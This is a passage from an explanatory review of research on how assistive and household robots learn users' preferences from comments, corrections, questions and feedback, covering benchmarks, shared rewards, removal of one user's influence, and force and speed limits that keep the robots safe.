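| Comparing pairs of settings | 30 min (the limit) | About 41 of 153 comparisons |

At that rate, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours, and the number that Torne and colleagues used for each task would take three to four. Software that chose only the most informative pairs would need fewer comparisons, but Shankar and colleagues argue that even this would be too demanding for people with severe impairments.

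A language model turned the comments into rules, such as keeping a medium distance by default and a larger one when approaching the person's side. Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences to the rules and found no errors. Three occupational therapists judged that the rules generally reflected what people had said and posed no practical risk.

The case for comments over the questionnaire is weaker. People found comments less mentally and physically demanding, but the questionnaire was quicker and may be enough for three settings. The researchers did not run the rules on a robot, and a person remotely controlled the arm in the videos. All the participants could speak or type, so the study provides little evidence about people who can do neither.

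### Learning habits during household tasks

*Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) considers chores such as loading a dishwasher. The person picks an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the place is wrong. These corrections concern where things belong, not the path of the robot's arm.

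The software uses a large neural network, trained on simulated people with many different preferences, to set the starting weights of a small linear model. The small model then learns from each correction during the task by logistic regression, which changes a weight more when the person's choice was more surprising. In the table's invented example with two shelves, the weight favours putting blue dishes on the bottom shelf. Each correction changes that weight by the difference between what the person did and the probability the model had given it.

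| Person moves a blue dish to | Weight afterwards | Probability of the bottom shelf |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bottom shelf | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Bottom shelf | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Top shelf | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Top shelf | −0.37 | 0.41 |

After two corrections in the other direction, the robot switches shelves. In simulation, the combined method placed objects more accurately from the start than the small model alone. It adapted about as well as a large network that kept retraining during the task, but used far less computation. This was true for both fixed and drifting preferences.

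Newman's doctoral thesis, *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (2024), argues that robots should keep learning in this way because people usually state their preferences outside the task. What they want may be different once they are doing it, and may change again as they work with the robot. The simulated person could move any misplaced object, but an assisted person who cannot reach the bottom shelf needs another way to show where the dish should go.

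A robot can also learn from the person's own part of the work. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot passes ingredients to someone making a pizza. The software assumes that one set of weights governs both what the person does and what they want the robot to do, so it learns from the person's actions as well as from the feedback buttons they press. Using both improved its estimates in simulation, and tests with real users showed a similar trend. People who need the most help would benefit least, because they do less of the task and so give the robot fewer actions to learn from.

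A robot can instead ask questions, which suits people who can answer more easily than they can act. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a text-based test with eight breakfast tasks and 16 simulated people, each with about 14 preferences, such as oat milk, iced tea or cereal poured before the milk. A language model plays the person and answers the robot's questions.

The researchers found that existing language models asked too few questions and did not follow the answers reliably. They trained a "student" model with help from a "teacher" that already knew the person's preferences. When the teacher would do something the student did not expect, the student proposed a question that might have helped. The software measured how useful the question was:

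usefulness = P(teacher's action | question) − P(teacher's action)

For example, if asking about toppings raises the probability of adding almonds from 0.05 to 0.60, the question scores 0.55. The student then trained on questions that scored above a threshold. With unseen simulated people, it satisfied preferences 8.6% more often than the untrained model and 6.1% more often than a model prompted to reason step by step.

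ADAPT covers the choice and order of subtasks, but not how a robot arm moves. Its simulated people also never tire of questions. For someone who spells out each answer with a switch, a yes-or-no question like "Almonds on your cereal, as yesterday?" would be much easier to answer than "What toppings would you like?"

### Preferences about movement, skills and subtasks

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that separates preferences by level. Motion preferences concern the robot's path or speed, such as keeping away from part of a table. Skill preferences concern how it performs one step, such as turning a mug's handle outwards. User-profile preferences affect which subtask it chooses, such as putting the mug on a coaster for someone who likes to protect their table. The benchmark has 37 such preferences and 312 simulated tasks.

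Its satisfaction score is 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for a completed task, depending on how well the robot followed the preference, and 0 for a failed task. The table shows results for the robot model π0.5 before and after training on demonstrations of the preferences.

| Preference | Tasks completed before training | Satisfaction before training | Satisfaction after training | Satisfaction after training, new layouts |
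|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

Before training, satisfaction with motion and skill preferences was a quarter of the completion rate. This ratio is consistent with every completed task earning only the lowest mark above zero. The robot finished the tasks but did little to follow the person's preferences for how to do them. A test of task success alone would have missed this.

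The drop in performance in new layouts is the bigger problem for a home, where people move things every day. Preferences were also hard to combine. After learning two preferences separately, the robot completed the task and followed both only 25% of the time.

Li and colleagues gave the robot every preference in words and left out any inference from past interactions, so the benchmark cannot test learning from a physical correction such as a push. However, its levels would suit such a test well. Researchers could replace the written preference with a few corrections and see whether the robot changed its behaviour at the right level.

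### Force, speed and contact

Washing or scratching someone involves preferences that have no counterpart in carrying a mug. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, simulate five kinds of care: scratching, tooth brushing, feeding, bed bathing and lifting a weak arm. The simulated person can have tremors, weak joints or a limited range of movement. Their preferences add a second part to the reward:

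reward = task reward + preference reward

The preference reward depends on whether the force and speed are within the ranges the person likes, and on how often the robot touches them again after the first contact. Counting repeat contacts discourages poking. In the scratching task, the robot can earn up to 1,000 points for the task and another 1,000 for the preferences. If a person's weights for force, speed and contacts are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three preferences account for 600, 300 and 100 of the preference points.

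The scratching task's target force is 3 newtons, so the policy that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons applied over 1,000 times that force.

The robot receives the simulated person's preferences as an input, but this does not guarantee that it can act on them. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained robots with five simulated people who cared strongly about speed, then tested the robots with 625 others. Performance fell significantly, almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to new preferences. The drop was much smaller when training included more people or a more representative selection. A robot trained with a few healthy students could have a similar problem with an older person who wants a lighter touch.

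Losey and colleagues' method learns from how a person's push changes the robot's path, so it cannot learn that the robot followed the right path but pressed too hard. The person would need to say "softer" or use a control that changes the force directly.

### A few rewards for many people

In a care home, a single reward for everyone would poorly serve people with unusual preferences, while learning a separate reward for each resident would take a lot of feedback. Suppose seven of ten residents score a fast robot 0.9 and a slow one 0.3, and the other three do the reverse. If the home has only a fast robot, the average score is 0.72, but three residents score it 0.3. If it has both a fast and a slow version, every resident can use one they score 0.9.

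Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, learn a small number of rewards, each for a group of people with similar preferences. They keep the number small partly for regulatory reasons. Medical exoskeletons in the United States, for example, need software validation and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every user's personal version.

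The method first trains a neural network to describe the robot's behaviour, using everyone's recordings but not their opinions. It then repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each person to the reward that best explains which recordings they marked good or bad.
2. It retrains each reward on its group's answers, with a small weight for everyone else's so that small groups do not rely on very few answers.

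A person might mark three recordings good, good and bad, where reward A gives the recordings scores of 1, 1 and −1, and reward B gives them −1, 1 and 1. The probability of a "good" mark is 0.73 for a score of 1 and 0.27 for a score of −1. The person's answers therefore have a probability of 0.39 under A and 0.05 under B. If the two groups were equally likely at first, the probability that the person belongs to group A is now 0.88.

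Kim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, with 30 scripted users who each labelled 50 or 100 short recordings. Three or five group rewards satisfied users better than one shared reward or a separate reward for each user, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. The separate rewards were too unreliable with so few labels.

Grouping users did not remove inequality. On a simulated four-legged robot, average satisfaction across the group sizes was 0.47, but only 0.17 for the worst-off users. Someone with an unusual disability may not fit any group well, so the group's reward would be better as a starting point than as a final answer. The experiments have not yet included real people's preferences or physical robots.

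### Removing one person's corrections

When people share a robot, each person affects what it learns from the others. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) is about removing a person's influence from the robot after they move out or withdraw consent. The goal is to get the robot that would have existed if that person had never taught it. Pathak and Krishna could determine what that robot would be like by rerunning a simulation with scripted users.

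Deleting the person's data may not be enough, because everyone else was correcting a robot that this person had already changed. Suppose Ann has taught a robot to carry mugs 30 cm above the table. Without her, it would carry them at 20 cm. Ben wants 10 cm. If Ben takes over completely, the software records 10 cm either way. If he only nudges the robot, the recorded action is a mixture:

recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × Ben's choice

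With α = 0.3, the software records 24 cm instead of the 17 cm it would have recorded without Ann. Even if the operator deletes Ann's corrections, her influence remains in Ben's corrections.

When users took over fully, the operator could get as close to the goal as random variation in training allowed by retraining the robot on everyone else's sessions in their original order. This held both in a delivery task and with a simulated arm. Mixing the remaining data and retraining once worked less well, mainly because it lost the order of the sessions. When users nudged the robot about 20 to 60% of the way towards their own choice, none of the methods fully worked.

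When a person pushes against a springlike arm, the robot still produces part of the movement, so the push is closer to a nudge than to a takeover. The corrections that feel most natural may therefore be hard to remove. But Pathak and Krishna tested robots that imitate actions, and a robot that learns reward weights might behave differently.

In another test, a harmful user taught the robot to put objects in the wrong place, which reduced success on the simulated arm from 60% to 33%. The other users could correct the bad placement by continuing to train the robot. In the delivery task, however, 15% of the harmful user's habit of choosing a particular route remained after eight more rounds because the software kept reusing the old corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced the figure to 2%.

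When one of three users was clearly harmful, a log of each user's teaching identified that user in 85 to 95% of runs. With six ordinary users, the log was no better than a count of corrections for ranking who had most influenced a behaviour. The log is also a privacy risk, so Pathak and Krishna recommend deleting it once the operator has removed the person's influence.

### Residents, carers and remote operators

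Corrections can conflict even when everyone means well. A resident may want a mug 20 cm away, where they can reach it, while a carer wants it 60 cm away to prevent spills. A robot that averages their corrections would place it at 40 cm, which may be both out of the resident's reach and too close to prevent spills.

Learning from pushes also favours whoever can push most often. If each push changes a weight by 0.2, nine pushes from the carer and one from the resident in the opposite direction leave a net change of 1.6 in the carer's favour. The software could instead estimate each person's preferences separately, so that extra pushes make an estimate more certain without giving that person more influence.

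The robot would still need a rule for disagreements. In Newman's thesis, a robot can treat other people as additional people to assist or as people it merely interacts with. A hierarchical reward could make the division more specific. For example, the carer might decide that medicine comes before breakfast, while the resident decides what to drink and how close the arm may come. The resident should normally make the final decision about how the robot touches their body. For the mug, the robot could suggest a cup with a lid, which might satisfy both people.

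Current robot models are not ready to resolve conflicts between a preference and a task on their own. When the two were incompatible in LIBERO-PeRM, the robot completed the task 33.3% of the time, followed the preference 29.2% of the time and did neither 37.5% of the time. The benchmark does not test whether a robot detects a conflict and asks for guidance.

A remote operator who helps a home robot through a difficult step could also teach it. RECAP, the training method from Physical Intelligence, treats every expert correction as good. But an operator may be skilled at gripping a mug and not know where the resident wants it. Software could use operators' corrections to improve the robot's skills and learn personal preferences only from the resident's choices. It would then have to record who gave each correction. Residents would also need to know when an operator can see into their home,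 and be able to refuse.

### Preferences that change

People in the FEAST study said how they wanted to control the robot could change with their energy during the day and with their medical condition over time. The therapists in the study by Shankar and colleagues noticed that someone may want frequent announcements from a new robot and fewer once they are comfortable with it. But the rules would stay the same until the person asked to change them.

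A simple solution is to give old corrections less weight. If the weight falls by 10% a day, a correction from 30 days ago keeps only 4% of its original weight. That suits habits that change gradually, but the robot would also forget a preference that comes up twice a year. For changes that recur, such as evening tiredness, the robot would do better to store separate preferences for different situations and let the person switch between them.

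The robot can also cause the change. Newman and colleagues cite evidence that a robot's help can affect a person's final decision. If a robot always puts the mug on the left, the person may get used to it and stop correcting it. The software could then treat the habit as a preference and become more confident in a choice it made itself.

Adapting to a robot is not necessarily bad. One of the people who helped design the feeding robot of Nanavati and colleagues was uncomfortable being fed by others and said of a robot, "I can learn to adapt to it." He valued feeding himself. But it is a problem if someone adapts only because changing the robot is too much trouble. The robot could occasionally offer an alternative when the person has time to consider it, and an engineer could treat a lack of corrections as weaker evidence of approval when the robot chose the original arrangement.

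### Corrections that would make the robot unsafe

A person may ask for something dangerous because they cannot see an obstacle, have misjudged the robot's speed or want to finish a meal quickly. If safety is only one weight in the reward, enough corrections can outweigh it. Suppose the reward subtracts 5 points for pressing too hard and adds 1 for finishing sooner. If corrections for slowness raise that 1 to 6, the robot will press too hard to finish sooner.

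Engineers can instead set limits that corrections cannot change:

choose the trajectory with the highest R(ξ; θ), among those whose force and speed stay within the limits

The feeding robot of Nanavati and colleagues stops if the measured force exceeds 1 newton as it approaches the face. A separate program checks the emergency stop and the force sensor 60 times a second, and the robot stops if it receives no all-clear message for half a second. In FEAST, the language model can make only approved kinds of changes. Shankar and colleagues restrict the language model to preset levels of speed and distance, and ask a person to review the rules if all ten attempts fail an automatic check. That check covers only the structure of the rules, so a well-formed rule could still be wrong for the person.

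Fixed force limits can also rule out things a person reasonably wants. A limit of 1 newton makes sense near the face but would prevent the 3-newton scratch in Assistax. Limits therefore have to depend on the task and the part of the body, and a therapist may need to adjust them for fragile skin or reduced sensation.

When a correction goes beyond a limit, the robot should tell the person and offer the closest safe alternative. Otherwise the person may keep pushing, and the software could wrongly treat each push as new evidence about what they want. The robot should never be able to override a stop command, and the person has to be able to operate the stop control even when tired.
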